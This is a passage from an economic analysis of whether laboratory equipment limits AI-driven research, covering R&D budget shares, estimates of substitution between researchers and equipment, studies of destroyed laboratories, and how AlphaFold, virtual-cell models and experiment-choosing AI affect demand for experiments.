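Materials, depreciation, small equipment and leases add up to 12% of research spending. Benjamin Jones's model assumes that everything except salaries makes up one third of it, which fits these accounts well, but most of that third is not clearly physical. The other 22% must include some physical costs, because a contractor who runs an experiment has to own or rent the instruments.

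International statistics usually count capital when a company buys it and leave out depreciation. On that basis, capital was about 5% of American companies' research spending in 2023. The companies bought $38 billion of assets for research, including $23.5 billion of machinery and equipment. These figures depend on how the survey asks about capital. According to an OECD note in CEIC's *United States Business Enterprise Investment on Research and Development*, the US survey has identified purchases of intangible assets more fully since 2021. That change substantially raised reported research capital, but the increase didn't reflect any additional instruments.

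Companies bought an average of $18,100 of machinery and equipment per full-time researcher, close to the $17,200 at universities. Spending varies widely between industries. Pharmaceutical companies spent $8.2 billion on research assets of all kinds, or $44,000 for each of the 185,000 research employees listed in NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others*. The information industry, which includes software and internet companies, spent $7.8 billion, or $16,000 for each of its 497,000 research employees. But equipment made up less than half of the pharmaceutical industry's research capital spending in 2022, and buildings made up a quarter, according to NCSES's *Capital expenditures in the United States*.

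Biotechnology companies with one to nine employees put 1% of their research spending into machinery and equipment in 2023 and 40% into paying others to do research, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*. Their experiments need as many machines as anyone else's, but the contractors own them. AI could help such a company plan ten times as many studies without a larger laboratory of its own, but the contractors would need ten times the capacity to run them.

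AI research is at the other extreme, because computing is its main equipment. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's expected costs for 2025 puts computing for research and training at $4.1 billion, and staff and everything else except running models for customers at about $2.9 billion. Even if every employee worked on research, computing would be 59% of the cost of that research. The company would spend $4.1 million on computing per researcher if it had 1,000 researchers, and about $2 million if it had 2,000. Either figure is more than a hundred times what universities spend on equipment per researcher.

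This comparison somewhat overstates how much equipment AI research uses, since part of the $4.1 billion goes to training models that the company then sells. It also compares computing that a company may rent with equipment that universities buy. But the gap is so large that adjusting for these differences would not close it. AI research depends on equipment more heavily than any field in the university table, even though it looks like desk work, as mathematics does.

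### Equipment and people have grown together

Equipment per scientist has risen fairly slowly over the long run. Growiec and colleagues estimate that American research capital per researcher grew about 1.3% a year between 1968 and 2019, nearly doubling over the period. Dollar figures can miss improvements in instruments such as DNA sequencers, depending on how statisticians adjust for quality.

At universities, by contrast, equipment's share of research spending fell slightly between 2010 and 2024, from 3.5% to 3.1%, after a low of 2.7% in 2018. Equipment purchases grew 68% over that period, before adjusting for inflation, while spending on salaries and benefits grew 99%. Research space also grew slowly, and not in every field. NCSES's *Science and engineering research space in academic institutions, by field* records increases of 48% in engineering and 37% in biology between 2007 and 2023.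 Computer science stayed at around five million square feet throughout, so the field seems to have expanded without needing much more space.

Equipment roughly keeps pace with people partly because universities often pay for both at once. A new professor in an experimental field normally receives a start-up package, a sum of money for equipping a laboratory and paying its first members. If chemists buy $47,000 of equipment a year per full-time researcher, the stock formula gives about $230,000 of equipment per researcher, so a group of five needs more than $1 million of it. An established group builds this up over many years, but a new one needs much of it at the start, which helps explain why start-up packages are large. A new mathematician can begin with a computer, a library and some money for travel.

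NCSES counts start-up packages as research spending by the university, but 6% of institutions could not report start-up and similar funds in 2024. Actual equipment spending is therefore probably a little higher than the official figures, especially in the experimental sciences.

A university that hires a hundred chemists budgets for their laboratories before they arrive, but it could start running a hundred AI researchers by paying only for computing, without buying any laboratory equipment. The past ratio of equipment to scientists is therefore a poor guide to the future ratio of equipment to researcher-equivalents, which could fall a long way before anyone decided to correct it.

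### Why a small share can still matter

If laboratories have divided their budgets well, a 3% share for equipment implies that 1% more equipment would raise output by about 0.03%. The share can't be used to predict the effect of far less equipment or far more thinking, so a small share doesn't mean that equipment hardly matters.

Suppose that equipment accounts for 3% of the research budget and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If a fire destroyed 99% of the equipment, output would fall by 75%. If research labour instead grew a hundredfold, output would rise about 25-fold, and equipment would become the main limit on progress. Adding 1% more equipment would then raise output by 0.76%, around 25 times as much as before.

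Budgets can also understate the value of an input when somebody else pays for it. A structural biologist who uses a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, often gets the time for free, so it appears as zero in the biologist's budget even if the whole project depends on it. If funders pay for people more readily than for machines, laboratories may also own less equipment than is ideal. An extra dollar of equipment would then add more to their research than an extra dollar of salary, and equipment's share of the budget would understate the effect of even a small change in equipment spending.

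Expanding equipment costs less if it is a small share of research spending. The earlier estimate that a hundredfold increase would take 90% of a country's output assumed that equipment makes up 30% of research spending. American universities and companies together buy only about $27 billion of movable equipment a year, or 0.1% of an economy of roughly $28 trillion, so buying a hundred times as much at today's prices would take about a tenth of output. If companies also needed a hundred times as many research buildings, leases, materials and small items, the total would be more than a third of output. A tenfold increase in movable equipment would cost about $270 billion a year, which is on the scale of what AI companies already spend on data centres.

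## Whether researchers and equipment can replace each other

Budgets show roughly what equipment is worth at today's mix of people and machines. Predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in research labour also requires the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, which is much harder to measure than budgets. Three groups have estimated it directly, from American patents, computer-vision papers and AI companies' spending. Others have studied how science changed after a government expelled scientists, or after bombs, fires and floods destroyed laboratories.

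### Direct estimates

Growiec and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 from American data for 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure new ideas. They fitted the constant-elasticity formula together with an equation that compares the growth of research capital relative to research labour with the change in capital's share of spending. If capital grows faster than labour but its share of spending falls, laboratories started using more capital per person only after its price dropped steeply, which suggests that it replaces people poorly.

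Growiec and colleagues' two preferred versions of the model gave estimates of 0.79 and 0.76, while versions that fitted the data less well gave estimates from 0.74 to 2.5. When they used productivity growth or highly cited patents instead of patent applications, the estimates were between 0.5 and 0.8. The preferred versions let the productivity of research capital rise and fall in a long wave. Nobody observes this wave directly, but in the model it alone accounts for the slow growth of patenting before the 1980s, the surge that followed and the slowdown after 2000. They acknowledge that companies may simply have become more willing to patent their inventions.

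A more serious problem is that they describe research capital as ranging from computers to the Large Hadron Collider, but calculate it from the research and development line in the US national accounts. Moylan and Okubo (2020) explain in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* that statisticians measure this investment by adding up the costs of doing research. Equipment has a separate line. In 2017 the accounts recorded $570 billion of investment in research and $1,144 billion of private investment in equipment.

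Since pay makes up about two thirds of what American companies spend on research, most of this "capital" is the accumulated cost of past work, including salaries. The elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 is therefore better evidence of how far new researchers can make up for a smaller stock of past research than of how far they can make up for missing equipment. For the same reason, the stock of instruments may have grown faster or slower than the 3.4% a year estimated for American research capital.

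In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) had a much better measure of equipment, the computing used to train each of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records. They compared models published in the same year by how much each improved on the standard results of the time. In image classification and object detection, 1% more computing was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. The elasticity of substitution was very close to one.

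This estimate has weaknesses too. It counts the computing used for the published model but not for the failed trials before it. Besiroglu and colleagues' approximation is accurate only near an elasticity of one, so it might miss a sharper limit on substitution when the mix of researchers and computing is far from usual. Their measure of skill also has no natural unit, so it is unclear what a hundred times as much human capital would mean.

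Besiroglu and colleagues think heavy dependence on equipment is good for long-run growth. By their estimates, an efficient computer-vision group would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing, compared with an equipment share of roughly 3% to 20% in American science and engineering. Companies can build more computers when computing becomes more productive, but the number of scientists grows only about as fast as the population. They calculate that if all American research became as dependent on equipment as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year instead of the historical average of 1.2%. This supports the view that laboratories will grow as needed, but only if people can make more of other instruments as easily as they make more chips.

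In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee.

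Their other model measures equipment by the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The result near zero rests on a very strong assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of the computing used to train each company's models, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs whose substitution the model is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be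 badly wrong. Zero and 2.58 are not reliable bounds on the true value.

| Study | Evidence | What counts as equipment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and colleagues | United States, 1968–2019 | Accumulated research spending | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Computer-vision models, 2012–2021 | Computing to train each model | About 1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, baseline | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | Computing for research | 2.58 |
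| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | The same companies | Experiments at the scale of the largest models | About 0 |

None of these studies gives a figure for chemistry or biology. For those fields, an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.75 is still an assumption.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes better ways to measure substitution in AI research. Companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. The question about doubling both is useful because extra researchers may add little for reasons unrelated to equipment, such as duplicating each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

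Managers would estimate the gains from doubling researchers, equipment, and both, and comparing the product of the first two gains with the third would reveal the elasticity. With a 30% equipment share and an elasticity of one, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.62 and doubling the equipment multiplies it by 1.23. Their product is 2, the same as the gain from doubling both. At an elasticity of 0.5, the separate gains are 1.54 and 1.18, and their product is only 1.81. A product smaller than the joint gain indicates that researchers and equipment are complements, even if researchers duplicate some work. The survey would suit a chemistry department just as well, but managers' estimates would have to be precise enough to distinguish 1.62 from 1.54.

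### Dismissed scientists and destroyed laboratories

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) uses these events to compare the value of scientists and facilities. The comparison is useful because neither the dismissals nor the bombs singled out departments whose research was already in decline. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical distance between a department's output and the average), while losing 10% of its facilities reduced it by 0.05. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

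In the short run, losing people reduced output four times as much as losing the same percentage of facilities. If output depends only on these two inputs and doubles when both double, people had a weight of about 80% and facilities about 20%. Part of the difference arose because the dismissed scientists included some of the leading people in their fields, whose loss did particular damage. Losing 10% of the staff could therefore mean losing much more than 10% of the talent. Many sciences have also come to rely on far more expensive equipment since then.

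Reconstruction complicates the long-run result. If a university rebuilds a fifth of its still-missing facilities each year, only about a tenth of the gap remains after ten years. Research output will then be almost back to normal whether the facilities were a minor convenience or indispensable. Rebuilding may even leave a department with newer instruments than the ones it lost. Dismissed scientists were harder to replace, because many had emigrated and a department without them had less to offer new recruits.

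The long-run result therefore shows that Germany could replace laboratories more easily than leading scientists, but it does not show that science could do without laboratories. Cheap AI labour could make laboratories harder to replace than scientists. If a company can add a thousand researcher-equivalents by renting chips, but a new laboratory takes years to build, a shortage of laboratories will cause the lasting damage.

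Wars usually disrupt both researchers and equipment. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. Physical destruction hit 22% of the top universities, about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and collaborations with Russian scientists fell by more than 40%. We can't tell from the fall in papers alone how much of it came from damaged equipment.

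Accidents at individual laboratories show the effect of losing equipment more clearly, because the scientists usually stay. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2021), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied explosions, fires, floods and similar events at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost specialised equipment or materials, built up over time for a particular purpose, produced substantially less for a long time afterwards.

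Scientists who recover quickly after losing equipment may have bought replacements, such as another centrifuge, rather than found ways to work without it. Buying replacements would be harder if every laboratory wanted them at once. Specialised equipment is different because a great deal of labour has already gone into it. A biologist may spend years breeding a strain of mice or adjusting a home-made microscope. AI could shorten the design and troubleshooting, so it may help more with rebuilding specialised equipment than with replacing a standard machine, although breeding the mice would still take time.

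Some scientists recovered by changing the direction of their research. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2021) reports that this was more common in older laboratories, whose equipment was presumably closer to obsolete. Their old equipment had been a reason to keep working on the same questions.

A shortage of mice had a similar effect. In 1989 a fire destroyed a large part of the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest mouse-breeding facility, and killed about 400,000 mice. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) traced the shortage of each strain to the scientists who depended on it. The paper found that the shortage mattered most to scientists who had no substitute for the missing mice, and that affected scientists did more exploratory work on topics new to them.

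Researchers can adapt to missing equipment by choosing questions that need less of it, which makes science as a whole more flexible than any one project. An AI system with a thousand possible projects could do this on a large scale, starting with those that the available instruments allow. But switching to another subject does little for someone who wants a treatment for a particular disease.

### A tenth less equipment and a hundred times the labour

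The effect of losing a small amount of equipment depends on how much equipment matters near today's mix of labour and equipment, but very little on the elasticity of substitution between them, so it is a poor way to estimate that elasticity. The next table uses the constant-elasticity formula with a 30% equipment share. It compares the effect of losing some equipment while labour stays the same with the effect of increasing labour a hundredfold while equipment stays the same.

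| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost with 10% less equipment | Output lost with 99% less equipment | Output with labour ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 47% | 53× |
| 1 | 3.1% | 75% | 25× |
| 0.75 | 3.1% | 89% | 10.9× |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 97% | 3.3× |

If 10% of the equipment disappears, output falls by about 3% at every elasticity in the table, and no study of departments or laboratories could distinguish a 3.1% fall from a 3.2% fall. But when labour grows a hundredfold, the same four elasticities imply gains ranging from threefold to 53-fold. Waldinger's finding that people matter more than facilities is compatible with all four. Studies of added equipment, such as one on how a new British synchrotron affected nearby scientists, cannot distinguish between the elasticities either unless the addition is enormous.

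A fire that destroys nearly everything in one laboratory comes closer to the case of abundant AI labour, because both leave each unit of research labour with about 99% less equipment. The predicted losses range from 47% to 97% across the elasticities, wide enough for a study to tell them apart. The study would need data on what fraction of their equipment each scientist lost and how much they borrowed.

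Even then, the result would not apply directly to a whole field. Scientists whose laboratory burns down can borrow a colleague's microscope, so their output falls less than it would if they had to do without one. When research labour multiplies everywhere, their colleagues are short of microscopes too. But a fire also interrupts projects designed around the lost equipment. With several years' warning, the scientists might have developed methods that needed less of it, and AI could help to find such methods. Borrowing therefore makes equipment look easier to replace than it is, while the lack of time to adapt makes it look harder, and nobody has shown which error is larger.

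### Growing backlogs

The spread of AI among scientists is a more direct test, since it adds research labour without adding instruments. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists about their use of AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If the sample was random, the gap of 16 percentage points is too large to be chance. This is the pattern we would expect if equipment caps the gains from AI.

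The scientists may still lack something other than equipment, such as time to prepare samples, and some of the hypotheses in their backlogs may not be worth testing. The quarter of scientists whose backlogs shrank may have used AI to rule out weak hypotheses or analyse results faster, which would be slight evidence that better thinking reduces the need for experiments.

Comparing scientists who do experiments with those who only analyse existing data would help show whether equipment is causing backlogs. If backlogs grew equally in both groups, equipment could not be the main reason. Researchers could also ask scientists what they would buy with another $100,000. An answer of "instrument time" would suggest a shortage of equipment, and "a technician" a shortage of staff.

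### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics fits the prediction that AI will help most in fields without laboratories. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

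Biologists use AI almost as widely as mathematicians, judging by Epoch AI's figures of 17% of biology preprints and 25% of mathematics preprints. So a lack of interest does not explain why mathematics moved first. But some of this AI use may only be help with English.

Computers can also check results more easily in mathematics than in biology. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step. Developers can therefore have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and automatically reward it for correct answers. On this explanation, AI advanced first in mathematics because models had better feedback to learn from, not because mathematics doesn't need laboratories.

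OpenAI's release provides a partial test of this explanation. A day after publishing, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. A proof checker would normally catch such an error, so those arguments had probably not been formally checked. The model can evidently produce mathematics on a large scale without a machine verifying each result before publication. The explanation could still hold, because the model may have learned to reason well by practising on problems that a computer could check.

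*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". People still have to read the proofs, correct them and work out which ones matter. A backlog can therefore build up even in a field without laboratories, which is another reason not to blame every backlog on equipment.

A better test would use fields where cheap checking and low equipment needs do not go together.

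| | A computer can score the results | No quick automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Little equipment | Mathematics, much of software | History, philosophy |
| Much equipment | AI research | Ecology, medicine |

If equipment is the main limit, history and philosophy should speed up about as much as mathematics, while a shortage of computing should slow AI research. If how easily results can be checked matters more, AI research should speed up and philosophy should lag. AI research is the most informative case because a computer can score a new model automatically, but training it may cost millions of dollars. The evidence from AI research is still limited. *TasteVal* found a small and uncertain gain from harder thinking, which gives little sign that easy scoring removes the need for equipment, but the test was too small to settle the matter.

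For experimental sciences, the two explanations are largely the same. A biologist checks a hypothesis by doing an experiment, which may take a scanner, a room full of mice and several weeks, whereas a proof checker needs only a computer. Biology lacks easy checks mostly because its experiments need equipment and time. The explanations differ for philosophy, where laboratory experiments would not settle most disputes.

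They also have different implications for the value of new laboratories. If models improve by learning from checked answers, a laboratory that produced many reliable results could help them improve in biology, somewhat as proof checkers did in mathematics. Its experiments would test today's hypotheses, and the results would also help train models to propose better ones. Equipment would then be worth more than its effect on current output suggests, and a field that built laboratories early might later need fewer experiments for each discovery.

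## How far prediction replaces experiment

A model that correctly predicts an experiment's result can save the equipment, materials and time the experiment would have used. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists have had free access to its predictions since 2021, long enough to see whether they stopped determining the shapes by experiment.

### The experiments behind AlphaFold

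A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. They usually grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, or freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope. Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one structure takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more.

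AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, partly by comparing the protein with related ones in other species. Amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. Every two years, teams test such programs in a contest called CASP by predicting structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, the level the judges regard as equal to an experimental result.

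AlphaFold reached this accuracy by learning from half a century of laboratory work. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, now holds more than 250,000 experimental structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* put the cost of replacing the archive at more than $23 billion when it held about 230,000 structures, or about $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold also used huge public collections of protein sequences, which exist because DNA sequencing became cheap.

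AlphaFold's database now covers more than 200 million proteins. Determining their structures by experiment would cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each, so most of the predictions did not replace experiments that anyone would have run. The same is true of most of CellGemma's simulations.

### Experiments after AlphaFold

Hill and Stein found that biologists produced experimental protein structures at almost the same rate between AlphaFold's release in July 2021 and early 2024 as they had before. This suggests that predictions had not replaced experiments. By early 2024, more than 60% of new structures came from data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. They also shifted only slightly towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, as the average AlphaFold confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by one point out of 100.

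One reason to keep experimenting is that the predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's usual shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached. A scientist told Berkeley Lab that there is "no substitute for experimental data" for that purpose. Structural biologists, who have spent years learning to do these experiments, may also continue out of habit after the results are no longer worth the cost.

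Many biologists use AlphaFold to make their experiments easier. An X-ray experiment produces a pattern of scattered rays, and working out a protein's shape from that pattern is much easier with a similar shape to start from. Before AlphaFold, biologists could do this for just under half of the crystal structures of proteins with no known relatives. Using predicted shapes as starting points raised that share by 21 percentage points. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes how predictions also help with electron microscopy, by supplying fine detail while the microscope shows how the parts of a protein fit together.

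Biologists may have used AlphaFold's help with this step to take on harder proteins, which would explain why the number of structures didn't rise. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the fall stopped after AlphaFold's release. Papers that cited AlphaFold covered 38% more novel proteins than other papers of the same period. Their raw X-ray data were also of lower quality, as expected for harder proteins.

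The number of structures may also have risen by too little to notice. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures. According to Sun and colleagues, papers citing AlphaFold accounted for about a fifth of new structures in 2024. If those researchers would have produced a third fewer without AlphaFold, it raised the total by only about 7%. This estimate may be too high, because the most productive biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold.

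AlphaFold also affected experiments in neighbouring fields. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that did not. Excluding work on structures, research grew 16% to 25% more on the proteins without one. The comparison can't show whether biologists did more experiments in total or moved from one group to the other. In one case, biologists studying fertilisation in zebrafish used AlphaFold to identify a sperm protein that might help sperm recognise eggs, and then did new experiments to check.

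Early-stage drug research showed no such shift, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep much of this work private. Hill and Stein suggest that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start a drug project, because researchers first need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Learning this takes experiments on cells and animals. AlphaFold has therefore eased the shortage of protein structures without reducing laboratory work, at least in its first few years.

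### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a living cell responds to a change, such as a drug or the loss of a gene. To collect data for such models, biologists turn down one gene at a time and measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effects of gene changes. None did better than deliberately simple methods, such as predicting the average response to all the gene changes already tested.

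Results from 2026 are similar. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including three simple ones for reference, and found that the complex models did not consistently outperform the simple ones. On cells from new donors, the predictions of all nine correlated above 0.9 with the measured response but identified only about 35% of the 50 most affected genes. A biologist using them to choose which genes to study next would have missed most of these. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that a linear method outperformed several deep models in cell types new to all of them.

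The scoring methods also have problems. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) point out that many models produce one predicted response, which evaluators copy to match the number of real cells. The statistical test counts every copy as new evidence, so even tiny predicted effects look certain. After allowing for this, Panagopoulos and colleagues got the best results from a random forest, a fairly simple machine-learning method, combined with a catalogue of what each gene does. The large models score better on some newer measures, and the question is still open according to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*.

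The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, holds a yearly contest for virtual cells. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, and that the winner combined deep learning with older statistics. The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell types without seeing any response from those cells, though they could train on any other data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencers and has an interest in selling more sequencing, won and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of cell measurements. According to the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments. Despite Illumina's commercial interest, its win fits the view that experimental data are the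 scarce input.

Cells are probably harder to predict than protein shapes because a protein usually has one main shape, whereas the effect of turning down a gene varies with the type of cell and with what the other genes are doing. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and each pair could behave differently in every cell type. The 2025 contest provided data on turning down 300 genes, one at a time, in one type of cell. *OCCAM* (2026) recommends measuring the same changes in many types of cell, and says researchers still have to establish whether the predictions can guide the choice of new experiments.

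### How good a prediction has to be

A prediction that is too inaccurate to replace an experiment can still help scientists choose which experiment to do. Its usefulness depends on its predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking matches the real outcome. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) measures this as a correlation, where 0 means the ranking is worthless and 1 means it is perfect.

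Suppose a laboratory scores n candidate drugs with a cheap test and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and real quality both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the chosen drug is

$$E = \rho\, m_n$$

where ρ is the predictive validity and m is the expected highest score among n candidates. Both quality and scores are in standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 on average, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.39. With a validity of 0.3, the best-scoring of 1,000 drugs is therefore only 0.97 standard deviations better than average.

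| Candidates scored | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 2.20 |

Raising a test's validity from 0.3 to 0.4 helps almost as much as scoring a hundred times as many candidates. A laboratory using a test with a validity of 0.3 would have to score about 17 million candidates to match a test with a validity of 0.5 used on 1,000. Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion by calculating how many of the chosen candidates are real successes. They found that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in validity can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates.

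In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and the cost of screening molecules later fell tenfold. Yet the research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened because the validity of the typical test fell. Once a good test has led to good treatments for a disease, researchers have less reason to keep working on that disease, so they are left with the diseases for which the tests are poor. This is a hypothesis, but the arithmetic shows that a small fall in validity could cancel very large gains in speed.

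An AI model that scores a million molecules overnight adds little if its scores barely correlate with what happens in patients. A second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first and has little connection to the real outcome. An AI model trained only on the results of a cheap laboratory test may have this fault, because it mainly predicts what that test would have shown.

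### Why better predictions need more experiments

Researchers have to compare a model's predictions with real outcomes to measure their validity. They need about 600 candidates with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual standard of significance, that a new model has a validity of 0.4 rather than the old model's 0.3. They can look up the shapes of proteins in the archive, but finding out whether drugs work in people requires a clinical trial for each of the 600.

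Laboratories also rarely follow up candidates that score badly, so they seldom find out which of these would have succeeded. Testing some of them would show how often the model is wrong about them, but it would use up experiments on drugs that will probably fail. Such testing is easier for a laboratory with spare capacity than for one with a long queue.

More thinking can raise validity without new experiments if the relevant measurements already exist. AlphaFold did this with the protein archive. Virtual cells are at an earlier stage, and both *OCCAM* and the 2026 contest results suggest they need more data.

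### When prediction raises the demand for experiments

Even a good prediction can increase the number of experiments rather than reduce it. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have modelled the use of predictions to choose experiments as a prioritised search. As Hill and Stein describe the model, AI ranks a large set of hypotheses, which helps most when experiments are expensive.

In a hypothetical search, a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials, ten of which work, and each test costs $1,000. Without a model, every candidate has a 1% chance of success. An AI model picks out 100 candidates that include six of the ten successes, so each of the 100 has a 6% chance and each of the rest about 0.4%. The laboratory runs a test only if the test's expected value is higher than its cost.

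| Value of each success | Tests without the model | Tests with the model | Successes without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 and 6 |
| $200,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 and 6 |

If a success is worth $50,000, an unguided test is worth only $500, which is too little for the laboratory to start the search. The model makes the search profitable, so the laboratory runs 100 tests it wouldn't otherwise have run. If a success is worth $200,000, the laboratory would have tested everything anyway, and using the model means it runs 900 fewer tests but misses four successes. AlphaFold's effect on structural biology looks more like the first case, since it made some difficult proteins worth attempting. The second case may be more common in drug discovery, where companies already screen large collections of molecules.

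AI also influences which topics scientists choose. Sun and colleagues note that other studies have found AI making individual scientists more productive while narrowing the range of ideas they pursue together. Data-rich topics attract researchers because models work best there. Sun and colleagues argue that whether AI narrows or widens that range depends on which projects' chances of success it improves most. Suppose a familiar project has a 40% chance of success and an unfamiliar one has a 10% chance, but success in the unfamiliar one is worth three times as much. The familiar project is the better choice, and it remains so if AI raises the chances to 60% and 12%. If AI raises them to 44% and 30% instead, the unfamiliar project has about twice the expected value of the familiar one.

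AlphaFold seems to have helped most with unfamiliar proteins, but virtual cell models may for now help most with cells like those they were trained on. In one set of cancer cells, Mao and colleagues found that models identified 21% fewer of the most affected genes when the test cells were less like the training cells. Scientists who relied on such models would have a reason to stay with well-studied cells, and would then collect little of the data that could improve the models for other cells.

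### Measured savings from choosing better experiments

The best measurement of how much AI saves by choosing experiments comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research tasks to AI models and to 24 human experts. The models designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% of the computing to get equally far. The comparison is demanding because the best of many attempts usually benefits from luck.

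The skill of picking the right experiment is often called research taste. An earlier essay, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, describes it as a multiplier on computing, since a researcher who has it learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* has made the essay's title out of date, but the description still holds. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a 30% equipment share, a 2.3-fold gain in equipment efficiency would raise the ceiling on output from 3.3 to 7.7 times the starting level.

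Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A year at that pace would increase it sixteenfold, and the ceiling would rise in proportion. The pace can't last indefinitely, because every problem needs a minimum amount of evidence, like the ten tests needed to find one compound among 1,000. In most fields, nobody knows how far today's experiments are from that minimum.

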